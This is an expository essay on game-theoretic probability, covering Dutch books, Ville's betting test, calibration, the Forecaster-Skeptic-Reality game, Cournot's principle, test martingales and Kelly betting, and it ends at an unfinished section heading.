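# Game-theoretic probability and betting martingales as a foundation for calibrated belief

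## Two ways to test a belief by betting

Game-theoretic probability bases probability theory on a betting game. The standard theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov put in its definitive form in 1933, starts from a set of possible outcomes and a rule that assigns a probability to each event. Shafer and Vovk (2001) built the game-theoretic version on ideas from a 1939 book by the French mathematician Jean Ville. In their game, one player announces probabilities, another bets imaginary money at those odds, and the outcomes are then observed. If the bettor grows rich without ever risking bankruptcy, that is evidence against the probabilities. The approach is of interest outside mathematics because it offers a standard for the beliefs of reasoners who have incomplete information and limited time to think.

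Before Ville, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to find out whether a person's probabilities contradict each other. Ville proposed betting against the probabilities over a long run of events and tracking the bettor's money. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, compares the two methods, which both begin by treating a probability as a price.

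### Probability as a price

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 prices this ticket at 0.7. At that price, the buyer gains 0.3 if it rains and loses 0.7 if it does not, while the seller loses 0.3 if it rains and gains 0.7 if it does not. Anyone who agrees with the probability has an expected gain of zero on either side of the trade, since 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If *p* is the price and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the net gain from buying *s* tickets is *s*(*y* − *p*), where *s* can be a fraction and a negative *s* means selling.

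People have disagreed about what makes a price right. Abraham de Moivre, writing in 1738, assumed that an uncertain payment has a definite value. De Finetti held that it has no such value, only a price that a particular person sets and at which she is willing to either buy or sell. Shafer adds two necessary caveats to de Finetti's view, which are that the person trades only with people who know no more than she does, and that the price is the one she would set if she were inclined to gamble at all.

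### Prices that fit each other

Suppose a forecaster prices the ticket on rain and the ticket on no rain at 0.6 each. A bettor sells her one of each and collects 1.2. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he pays her 1 and keeps 0.2.

| Weather | Her gain on the rain ticket | Her gain on the no-rain ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Dry | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

If she had priced both tickets at 0.4, he would have bought the pair for 0.8 and collected 1. He can make a sure profit by buying or selling both tickets unless their prices add up to 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes the person who quoted the odds lose whatever happens. De Finetti called probabilities coherent if they allow no Dutch book, and incoherent otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book for each way of breaking the basic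 axioms of probability: a negative price, a price other than 1 for something certain, and a price for "either A or B" that differs from the sum of the prices for A and for B when the two cannot both happen.

De Finetti's theorem turns this into an exact condition. As *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states it, the probabilities someone gives to a finite collection of events are consistent with some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. One half has a short proof. If the prices come from a distribution, then under that distribution every ticket has an average net gain of zero, and so does every combination of tickets. A combination whose average gain is zero cannot make a profit in every case.

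For the other half, Andrews and Sarkar work out how much a bettor can guarantee himself. Divide the possibilities into the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if outcome *j* belongs to event *i* and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses stakes *b*ᵢ whose sizes add up to at most 1, and he wants the largest possible worst-case profit:

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

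The minimax theorem allows the two optimizations to be swapped, so this guaranteed profit equals the distance from the stated prices to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest discrepancy on any single event. The profit is therefore zero exactly when the prices are coherent, and otherwise it measures how incoherent they are. In the rain example, the nearest coherent prices are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 below the forecaster's quote. The bettor who sells half a ticket of each kind takes in 0.6, pays out 0.5, and keeps 0.1.

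It is less clear what a Dutch book proves about the person vulnerable to it. She may never meet a clever bettor, or may refuse to bet, so she may never actually suffer the sure loss. The philosopher Alan Hájek also pointed out that if a set of bets guarantees her a loss, taking the opposite sides would guarantee her a win, which seems to give her as good a reason to be incoherent as to be coherent. He showed that this symmetry breaks down if she accepts favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Both de Finetti and Frank Ramsey, the English philosopher who mentioned the idea before him, regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and that seems the safer reading. The forecaster above has put a value of 1.2 on a pair of tickets that is certain to pay 1, which is a mistake even if nobody ever profits from it.

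Preferences can be exploited in a similar way. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent given its own preferences, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. Expected-utility maximization means choosing the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the agent's probabilities, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome.

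### Prices that fit what happens

A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster is certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150%, yet no one can make a Dutch book against her. Conversely, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that a model can predict accurately at every input and still be open to a Dutch book that plays out over time. In the books they study, the bettor exploits a difference between the model's present prices and its expected prices after new data arrive.

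Ville's test uses the outcomes. Shafer states the idea as a principle: "a strategy will not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor". The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets each round at the prices the forecaster announces, but he may never stake so much that his capital could fall below 0. Without this limit the test would be worthless, because a gambler with unlimited credit could bet at even odds, double his stake after every loss, and come out ahead as soon as he won once, however good the forecasts were.

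Suppose a forecaster announces 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain every morning for thirty days, and these forecasts serve as prices for tickets that pay 1 if correct. The two prices add up to 1, so no Dutch book exists on any morning. Suppose also that a bettor has decided beforehand to spend 40% of his current capital on rain tickets each morning. A wet day then multiplies his capital by 1.4, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.6. If it rains on 24 of the thirty days, he ends with 1.4²⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 150, times his starting capital, and he never risks bankruptcy. The forecasts were consistent with each other but matched the weather poorly. With fifteen wet days and fifteen dry ones, the same strategy would have left him with about 0.07 times his starting capital.

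A factor of 150 is worth taking seriously because, if the true probability of rain had been 0.5 each day, whatever the weather before, his chance of reaching 150 would have been at most 1 in 150. Shafer therefore presents Ville's principle as a descendant of an older one, which he names after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. It says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Statisticians have used the betting version to test hypotheses. In *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the statistician bets against a hypothesis in a game where no strategy can systematically make money if the hypothesis is true. The ratio of final to initial wealth measures the evidence against the hypothesis.

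Incoherent prices also fail Ville's test, provided that the bettor may bet on all the events in question, because he can get rich before the weather is known by selling pair after pair of the 0.6 tickets. If the prices are coherent, Shafer and Vovk observe, the world can always turn out in such a way that he makes no money. Coherent prices can therefore pass Ville's test, but whether they do depends on what actually happens.

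De Finetti had no need to ask this question, because on his view a person's prices only systematize her choices among risky options and need not match what happens in the world. Shafer and Vovk regard Ville's principle as a bridge between the mathematics and the world, not as a theorem. In their wording, no strategy can both be certain to avoid bankruptcy and have a reasonable chance of making the bettor rich. They deliberately leave "reasonable chance" undefined because of the principle's bridging role. A person who wants only to keep her own choices in order can do without the principle, but someone who wants to know whether to rely on another person's forecasts needs it or something that serves the same purpose.

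Ville's test usually needs a run of events, because a bettor can't multiply his money by much on a single forecast of 0.4. To apply the principle to a one-off event, Shafer has to imagine it as part of a longer sequence of similar events with similar probabilities, and deciding which events are similar takes judgement.

### Calibration

The most familiar way to compare forecasts with outcomes is to check calibration, which doesn't involve betting. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain.

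Like Ville's test, this one needs many forecasts. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) quotes an explanation formerly on the UK Met Office's website that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but you would expect rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast over a long run. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain why calibration is useful. A traveller who hears the forecast in a strange city has no record to show him what a local "70%" means. If he knows that the forecasts are calibrated, he can apply his own rule straight away. A timid traveller might take an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 20%, and a hardy one only above 99%.

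A bettor can profit from a badly calibrated forecaster. If only four in ten of her "70%" days are wet, he sells rain tickets on those days and sits out the rest. But good calibration does not protect her from every bettor. Suppose wet and dry days strictly alternate and she announces 0.5 every day. She is calibrated, since half of those days are wet, but a bettor who has noticed the pattern can put all his capital on the right outcome each day and double it, which gives him 1,024 times his starting capital after ten days. A bettor who reacts only to the announced price makes the same bet every day, because the price is always 0.5, and makes no profit over time.

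### Limiting the bettor

Whether a forecaster passes depends on which bettors she faces. A class of strategies is the set of betting strategies that count for the test. It might contain only those that react to the announced price, or all those that a computer can carry out within a certain time. A larger class makes the test harder. The class cannot contain every possible list of thirty daily bets, because one of those lists is right every day and, at even odds, multiplies the capital by 2³⁰, or about a billion. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 would then fail even if the weather really were a series of coin tosses. Requiring the bettor to fix his strategy in advance solves this problem, because he cannot know beforehand which list will be right.

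That remedy fails when the uncertainty concerns something the bettor could calculate. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which only arithmetic can settle. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, she must give it probability 0. A person who has not done the calculation, and who sensibly says 0.1 because there are ten digits, is incoherent by de Finetti's standard. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bettor can exploit her just by knowing one logical fact that she does not. To be safe from every Dutch book, she would have to be logically omniscient, which means knowing every consequence of what she knows.

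Ville's test has the same problem. Whether a price passes can depend on what the bettor is able to compute. Suppose the forecaster offers tickets at 0.1 on a long series of claims, each saying that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A bettor who can compute the digits stakes all his capital on each true claim and multiplies it by ten each time. If the digits behave as randomly as they appear to, a bettor who can't compute them in time will win on about one ticket in ten and gain nothing in the long run.

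Even a modest list of everyday statements can be too much to check. Fifty yes-or-no statements with no logical connection between them allow 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, about a quadrillion. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on the known result that checking a set of probabilities for full coherence is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The paper therefore limits the bettor to books that involve at most *k* statements following certain rules of inference. For a fixed *k*, the check runs in polynomial time, and a reasoner with limited resources can then be coherent up to some level and incoherent above it.

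The prices of 0.6 and 0.6 already fail at level two. On a day that cannot have both rain and snow, no two of the prices 0.3 for rain, 0.3 for snow and 0.8 for "rain or snow" conflict. Only a bettor who looks at all three can buy the first two tickets for a total of 0.6, sell the third for 0.8 and keep the difference.

Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bettor's computing time instead. They require that no strategy computable in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits from a reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. Prices are unexploitable by a class of strategies if no strategy in that class can do this. A price of 0.1 on a distant digit of π can meet the polynomial-time requirement if no quick method exists for predicting such digits, even though a bettor with enough time could compute the digit.

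## The game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

The thirty mornings of rain bets in the previous section already follow the rules of a game. Shafer and Vovk call its players Forecaster, who announces probabilities, Skeptic, who bets at them, and Reality, who decides the outcomes. Skeptic starts with a capital of *K*₀ = 1. When the outcomes are yes-or-no events, each round *n* = 1, 2, 3, … goes as follows:

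1. Forecaster announces a probability *p*ₙ between 0 and 1.
2. Skeptic announces a stake *s*ₙ, which can be any real number.
3. Reality announces *y*ₙ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
4. Skeptic's capital becomes *K*ₙ = *K*ₙ₋₁ + *s*ₙ(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ).

Skeptic must choose his stakes so that his capital cannot fall below 0, whatever the other two do. If he buys tickets, the worst outcome is *y*ₙ = 0, which costs him *s*ₙ*p*ₙ, so he can afford at most *K*ₙ₋₁/*p*ₙ of them. If he sells, the worst outcome is *y*ₙ = 1, so he can afford to sell at most *K*ₙ₋₁/(1 − *p*ₙ). As Shafer explains, Skeptic must stay solvent throughout the game, not just at the end, because a Skeptic who fell into debt might never get out. Reality can always stop him from making money by choosing 0 whenever he buys and 1 whenever he sells.

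Here are three days of rain forecasts.

| Round | Forecast *p*ₙ | Stakes he can afford | Stake *s*ₙ | Outcome *y*ₙ | Gain | Capital *K*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 to 2 | 0.8 | 1 (rain) | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −4.67 to 2 | −2 | 0 (dry) | +1.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −3.5 to 14 | 5 | 0 (dry) | −1.0 | 1.8 |

On the second day Skeptic thinks 0.7 is too high and sells two tickets. On the third day he thinks 0.2 is too low and buys five. It doesn't rain, so he loses the 1.0 he paid for them. If it had rained, his capital would have risen to 6.8.

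Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality move in that order and see each other's moves, but the rules otherwise leave them free. Forecaster needs no plan for her later forecasts, and one person may even play both Forecaster and Reality, as Shafer (2023) notes in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*. This freedom suits a meteorologist who works from weather maps and a computer model that her colleagues keep revising. She can give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 without knowing what she would have said if last week had been dry. The standard theory would treat her forecasts as conditional probabilities from a single distribution fixed at the start, which would include a forecast for every possible past. Shafer and Vovk's theory needs no such distribution, and they consider this its most striking difference from the standard theory.

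### What an event costs

A strategy for Skeptic is a rule that sets his stake on each round based on everything the players have announced so far. The resulting sequence *K*₀, *K*₁, *K*₂, … is the strategy's capital process. According to *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006), Ville used the word "martingale" first for the strategy and then for the capital process. Joseph Doob adopted the word but defined it without reference to a gambler, and today's textbooks use his definition.

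Capital processes can be used to price events that take several rounds to settle. The method goes back to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654. *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) works through one of their problems, in which two gamblers, Peter and Paul, have to break off a game and divide the prize of 64 pistoles. Peter is one round short of winning and Paul is two short. Fermat imagined that they would play two more rounds whoever won the first. Paul takes the prize in one of the four equally likely results, so he should get 16 pistoles. Pascal objected that there are only three results, because the game ends if Peter wins the next round, and he reasoned backwards instead. If Paul wins the next round, the two are level and his position is worth 32. He now has an even chance of 32 or nothing, which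 is worth 16.

Pascal's reasoning also gives a betting strategy. Starting with 16 pistoles, Paul can stake them all on winning the next round and, if he wins, stake the resulting 32 on the round after. He ends with 64 if he wins both rounds and with nothing otherwise. If the prize is 1 instead of 64, he needs 1/4, which is the probability that he wins both rounds.

In the game with Forecaster, Skeptic does not know the later prices, so he may have no plan that leaves him with exactly 1 if an event happens and exactly 0 if it does not. The upper probability of the event is the smallest starting capital (or the infimum of such capitals, if there is no smallest) from which he can guarantee at least 1 if the event happens, without ever risking negative capital. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the event does not happen. If the two are equal, their common value is the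 event's probability.

Take the event that Forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 or less on each of the first five days and it rains on all five. Its upper probability is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Skeptic can start with that sum and spend all he has on rain tickets every morning. Each wet day multiplies his money by at least five, so he has at least 1 after five of them. If Forecaster announces more than 0.2 on some morning, the event has already failed and he can stop. A smaller sum would not be enough if she announced exactly 0.2 each time. By contrast, the event that it rains on both of the first two days has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0, because Forecaster is free to announce 1 on both mornings or 0 on both. The rules alone therefore give a useful probability to a mismatch between the forecasts and the weather, but not to the weather itself.

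An event happens almost surely in this game if Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes him infinitely rich whenever the event fails. In standard probability theory, "almost surely" means that the event has probability 1 under some assumed distribution.

### The law of large numbers

The law of large numbers for this game is that the average of *y*ₙ − *p*ₙ almost surely tends to 0. The proportion of wet days therefore approaches the average forecast, even if the forecasts change from day to day. Shafer and Vovk (2001) prove this in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers* by giving Skeptic an explicit strategy.

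Suppose first that he fixes a fraction ε of at most 1/2 and always buys ε*K*ₙ₋₁ tickets. Since *y*ₙ − *p*ₙ lies between −1 and 1, he can lose at most the fraction ε of his capital in a round, and he never goes bankrupt. Each round multiplies his capital by 1 + ε(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ), so the logarithm of his capital is a sum:

ln *K*ₙ = Σ ln(1 + ε(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)), with *i* running from 1 to *n*.

For every *x* from −1/2 upwards, ln(1 + *x*) is at least *x* − *x*². Write *A*ₙ for the average of *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ over the first *n* rounds. The terms *x* then add up to ε*nA*ₙ, and the terms *x*² add up to at most ε²*n*. Therefore

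ln *K*ₙ ≥ ε*n*(*A*ₙ − ε).

If Skeptic's capital never exceeds some number *C*, then *A*ₙ ≤ ε + (ln *C*)/(ε*n*). The last term tends to zero as *n* grows, so the average eventually stays below any given level above ε. If it doesn't, Skeptic's capital is unbounded.

Suppose that over 1,000 days the frequency of rain exceeds the average forecast by 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the inequality gives ln *K* ≥ 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10, so Skeptic has at least 22,000 times his starting capital. This bound is crude: if Forecaster always said 0.5 and it rained on 700 of the days, Skeptic would have about 140 million times his starting capital.

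By the same argument, a Skeptic who sells ε*K*ₙ₋₁ tickets every round forces the average up to at least −ε. To force it to 0, he splits his capital of 1 into accounts. For each of the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, he opens one account that buys and one that sells. He puts 1/4 in each account of the first pair, 1/8 in each of the second, and half the previous amount in each later pair, which adds up to exactly 1. If the average does not tend to 0, then it keeps going above one of these fractions, or below minus that fraction, by a fixed margin. The buying or selling account for that fraction then grows past every bound, and so does the total, because no account can go below 0.

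Skeptic's capital might exceed every bound but keep falling back, whereas "infinitely rich" means that it tends to infinity. So Skeptic splits his money once more, among copies of the whole strategy. He puts 1/2 into a copy that stops betting when it has doubled its money, 1/4 into a copy that stops when it has quadrupled its money, and so on. Each copy that reaches its target keeps at least 1 from then on. If the original strategy's capital exceeds every bound, every copy reaches its target, so Skeptic's total capital tends to infinity.

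The proof uses no probability measure and does not assume that the days are independent or that the weather is random. Even if Reality knows Skeptic's whole strategy and chooses each outcome to hurt him, it cannot both keep him from becoming infinitely rich and hold the average away from 0. Shafer and Vovk point out that each half of the law needs only one kind of trade. If Skeptic can buy but not sell, he can still make sure that outcomes do not exceed the forecasts in the long run, though they may fall short. They give the example of the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders set a price before each US presidential election for a contract that pays $1 if the Democrat wins. If this trading went on forever, either the average price would approach the frequency of Democratic victories or someone starting with $1 could become infinitely rich.

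The law concerns only the overall average. Suppose half the days are wet, and Forecaster says 0.1 before every wet day and 0.9 before every dry one. Her average forecast is 0.5, which matches the frequency of rain, but every forecast favors the wrong outcome. Skeptic can profit from this by betting only on days when the forecast falls in a given range. According to Shafer and colleagues, it is also almost sure that if infinitely many forecasts lie between two rational numbers *a* and *b*, the frequency of rain on those days ends up between *a* and *b*.

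The same inequality also gives a result for a finite number of rounds. Skeptic puts half his capital into buying with ε = 0.1 and half into selling. If the average is off by 0.2 or more in either direction after 1,000 days, he has at least 11,000 times his starting capital. The upper probability of so large an error is therefore at most about 1 in 11,000.

### Where betting and measure theory agree

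In standard, or measure-theoretic, probability, Forecaster has a probability distribution *P* for the whole sequence of outcomes, and each day she announces the probability of rain given the weather so far. Ville proved in 1939 that in this setting, whatever strategy Skeptic uses, the probability that his capital ever reaches 1/*a* is at most *a*. This is called Ville's inequality. Ville also proved the converse, that for any event with a probability below *a*, Skeptic has a strategy that takes his capital to 1/*a* if the event happens. An event's upper probability therefore equals its ordinary probability.

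When a fixed number of rounds settles the event, Skeptic bets so that his capital always equals the event's current probability divided by its original probability. His capital starts at 1 and ends at 1/*P*(event) if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Paul's plan is the same strategy with a starting capital of 16. As he wins, his chance of the prize goes from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1, and his money goes to 32 and then 64.

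Ville's theorem assumes that the forecasts come from a probability distribution. Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, removes this assumption for the yes-or-no game. He considers every forecasting system, meaning every rule that turns past outcomes into the next forecast. Each system gives a probability to any event that concerns forecasts and outcomes, and he takes the highest of these probabilities. He proves that this worst-case probability equals the upper probability in the betting game for all Borel sets, which include practically every event useful in a test. In the five-day example, a system that always announces 0.2 gives the event a probability of 0.00032, and no system gives it a higher one.

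In *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, which he labels work in progress, Frongillo (2025) uses the order of moves in another game to explain why the two calculations agree. Gambler chooses a betting strategy, and World chooses a probability distribution over outcomes. World's payoff is the expected value of *X* − *Z*, where *X* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is Gambler's net winnings.

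If Gambler moves first, World can respond with the outcome that is worst for him. The value of the game is then the upper probability, the smallest sum that, together with his winnings, covers *X* in every case. If World moves first, it must choose a distribution under which the available bets have no expected profit, because Gambler would otherwise scale up a profitable bet without limit. World's payoff is then the probability of the event, so the value of the game is the highest probability that any such distribution gives the event. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the measure-theoretic number cannot exceed the betting number. The two are equal exactly when the order of moves doesn't affect the value, which is called minimax duality. On this reading, Pascal's bets and Fermat's equal weights for the four results are the best strategies for Gambler and World in the same game.

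Frongillo proves a general theorem of this kind for games with finitely many rounds, even when a round can have infinitely many possible outcomes. The theorem lets a mathematician infer from a standard result that a matching betting strategy exists, although the proof does not construct the strategy. The standard result must cover processes in which each outcome can depend on earlier ones, provided the bets remain fair, so a theorem about independent coin tosses alone would not qualify. No theorem this general is known for games with infinitely many rounds, so the law of large numbers is proved with explicit strategies like the one above.

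Frongillo also traces the failures of duality to countable additivity, the standard axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Duality always holds if World may choose distributions that break this axiom and every mixture of two available gambles is also available.

### From the game to the world

The mathematics so far gives us no reason to expect anything about the weather. By the law of large numbers, either the average tends to 0 or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich. To conclude that the average will tend to 0, we have to assume that Skeptic will not become infinitely rich, which no theorem can prove.

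The standard theory has the same gap, and the traditional way to close it is Cournot's principle, which rules out any very improbable event singled out in advance. In his 1843 treatise, Cournot argued that a heavy cone balanced on its tip is mathematically possible but physically impossible, because its probability is vanishingly small. He also held that only this principle gives probability theory any substance, a view that the French mathematician Paul Lévy developed in the 1920s. In 1933 Kolmogorov included the principle as one of two rules for applying his axioms, the other being that probabilities approximate frequencies in repeated trials. Shafer argues that Kolmogorov needed only Cournot's principle, because it follows from the mathematics that in a long series of trials the frequency is very likely to be close to the probability. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*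 (2024) treats the principle as the criterion for whether a given probability measure belongs to a given experiment.

The betting form is Ville's principle from the previous section, that Skeptic will not multiply the capital he risks by a large factor. In an infinite game, the principle becomes that he will not get infinitely rich. When the forecasts come from a known distribution, the two forms are equivalent by Ville's theorem. The betting form also applies when there are only prices, as in the meteorologist's case. In either form, someone has to choose a threshold. The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested neglecting a probability of one in a million on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on that of the cosmos.

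Critics reply that events of tiny probability happen all the time. When a lottery draws five numbers out of 90, one of the 43,949,268 possible combinations always comes up. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms have called Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy", in a passage that Shafer (2024) quotes in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) concedes that the principle is false as it stands and states two conditions that it leaves implicit. Someone must specify the event before the trial, and the trial must take place only once, because with enough events or enough trials something improbable becomes likely.

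These conditions are harder to overlook in the betting game, because nobody can bet after the draw. A Skeptic who spreads his capital evenly over all 43,949,268 combinations at fair prices gets back exactly what he paid. He can get rich only by picking the winning one beforehand. Shafer adds that people should make predictions only from high probabilities that a simple betting strategy can establish. Any particular lottery ticket will very probably lose, but nobody could go through the tickets predicting that each one will lose.

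A further objection is that Skeptic's wealth, however large, does not contradict the forecasts. The textbook writer Emanuel Czuber made this point against the older principle when he insisted that an event of even the smallest probability can happen. If the forecasts are right, Skeptic may still have a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 of multiplying his capital by 1,000. Infinite wealth would be different, but no one will ever observe it. So no finite record can strictly refute the claim that Skeptic will not get rich.

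In 2001 Shafer and Vovk gave the name "fundamental interpretative hypothesis" to the assumption that Skeptic will not become rich without risking bankruptcy. Users of the theory may adopt it or not. Those who do can reject the game as a model of the world when an event of low probability occurs, but this is a decision rather than a deduction. In Shafer's 2023 version, which he calls the fundamental principle for testing by betting, the evidence is a matter of degree, and Skeptic's success counts more against Forecaster the more money he ends up with for each unit he risked.

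The 2023 principle answers the objection because it no longer rules anything out as impossible. But whereas the 2001 hypothesis, combined with the law of large numbers, implies that the average will tend to 0, the 2023 principle is only a way to judge Forecaster after the outcomes are known. Anyone who wants to predict must still be willing to bet that Skeptic won't get rich. The standard theory has the same limitation, because every finite record is logically possible under forecasts that are never exactly 0 or 1. If Skeptic turns 1 into 11,000 over a thousand days, an observer can still attribute it to luck, but if the forecasts were good, the chance of such luck was at most 1 in 11,000.

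## A gambler's capital as evidence against a forecast

A test martingale is Skeptic's capital over time under any strategy that follows his rules, so it starts at 1 and can never fall below 0. In *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) treat its current value as the current strength of the evidence against the forecasts. The evidence can weaken if later outcomes fit the forecasts better than earlier ones did.

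### The alternative behind a bet

Suppose Forecaster gives heads a probability of *p* on the next toss of a coin, and Skeptic places a bet that will multiply his capital by *a* on heads and by *b* on tails. Because he bets at her odds, the average factor under her forecast is 1:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = 1.

Neither term is negative, because his capital cannot go below 0. Two non-negative numbers that add up to 1 can serve as probabilities, so write *q* for *pa* and 1 − *q* for (1 − *p*)*b*. Then *a* = *q*/*p* and *b* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). Whichever way the coin lands, Skeptic's capital changes by the probability that *q* gives to the result, divided by the probability that Forecaster gave it. After *n* tosses he has

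*K*ₙ = *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) / *P*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ),

where *P* multiplies together the probabilities that Forecaster gave to the actual results and *Q* does the same with the values of *q*. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. The reasoning also works backwards: a Skeptic who starts with an alternative *q* can turn it into a bet by buying *K*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) tickets on heads, where *K* is his current capital.

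In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), Shafer calls *Q* the alternative implied by the bet. Skeptic need not believe *Q* or even have thought of it. A bet made on a whim still has an implied alternative, which anyone can work out.

Suppose the forecast is always 0.5, and Skeptic spends a fifth of his capital on heads tickets before every toss. Heads multiplies his capital by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, so his implied alternative is a 0.6 chance of heads. If 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, his capital is multiplied by 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. That sequence is about 7.5 times as probable for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time as for a fair one.

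### Ville's inequality

How impressive is 7.5? By Ville's inequality, if the forecasts are right, the chance that Skeptic's capital ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*.

To prove it, let Skeptic follow his strategy but stop betting as soon as he has *c* or more. Every bet is fair if the forecasts are right, so his expected capital after *n* rounds is still 1. Let π be the probability that he has reached *c* by then. He holds at least *c* in those cases and at least 0 in all others, because he may not go into debt, so his expected capital is at least *c*π. Since his expected capital is 1, π ≤ 1/*c*. This holds for every *n*, so the chance that he ever reaches *c* is also at most 1/*c*.

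With *c* = 20, the bound is 5%, a common standard for rejecting a hypothesis. If the coin in the example keeps landing heads 60% of the time, the logarithm of Skeptic's capital grows on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per toss. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. His capital is about 7.5 after 100 tosses and passes 20 near toss 149. With a fair coin, the chance that it would ever get that far is at most 1 in 20.

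### How much to stake

Skeptic could have staked a different share of his capital on heads. The table shows the result for four shares when 60 of 100 tosses are heads.

| Share staked | Factor on heads | Factor on tails | Growth per toss (nats) | Capital after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.002 | 0.78 |
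| 100% | 2 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

If the chance of heads really is 0.6, staking everything on each toss gives the highest expected capital, about 83 million after 100 tosses. But that average comes entirely from the case where all 100 tosses are heads, which has a chance of less than one in 10²², and in every other case the gambler goes bankrupt.

In 1956, John L. Kelly Jr. proposed a better target, the expected logarithm of capital. Each bet multiplies capital by some factor. The logarithms of these factors add up, and by the law of large numbers their average per toss approaches its expected value. A gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm therefore gets the fastest long-run growth. He also never risks everything on an outcome he thinks might fail.

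Kelly's rule tells Skeptic to bet on the alternative he thinks is true. Suppose the true chances are *Q* and he bets on some alternative *R*. His expected growth per toss is

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) − *D*(*Q*‖*R*),

where *D*(*Q*‖*P*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) is the relative entropy of *Q* with respect to *P*. The formula follows from splitting ln(*R*/*P*) into ln(*Q*/*P*) − ln(*Q*/*R*) and averaging each part under *Q*. Relative entropy is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, a fact known as Gibbs's inequality. Skeptic therefore does best with *R* = *Q*, and his growth rate is then exactly *D*(*Q*‖*P*). For a true chance of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.5, that is the 0.020 nats found above.

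In the table, staking half of what Kelly's rule recommends reduces growth by only a quarter, but staking twice as much as it recommends produces a slow loss. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that some stock-market investors who follow Kelly stake only a fraction of the recommended amount, which makes sense if they are unsure of their alternative.

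Small errors in a forecast take a long time to expose. If the forecast for heads is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.51, the best possible growth rate is 0.0002 nats per toss, and Skeptic's capital needs about 15,000 tosses to reach 20. If the true chance may be arbitrarily close to the forecast, no strategy can guarantee any growth, and in the worst case none does better than not betting. For this reason, *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) measures growth only over alternatives at least some minimum distance from the hypothesis.

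### Stopping at any time

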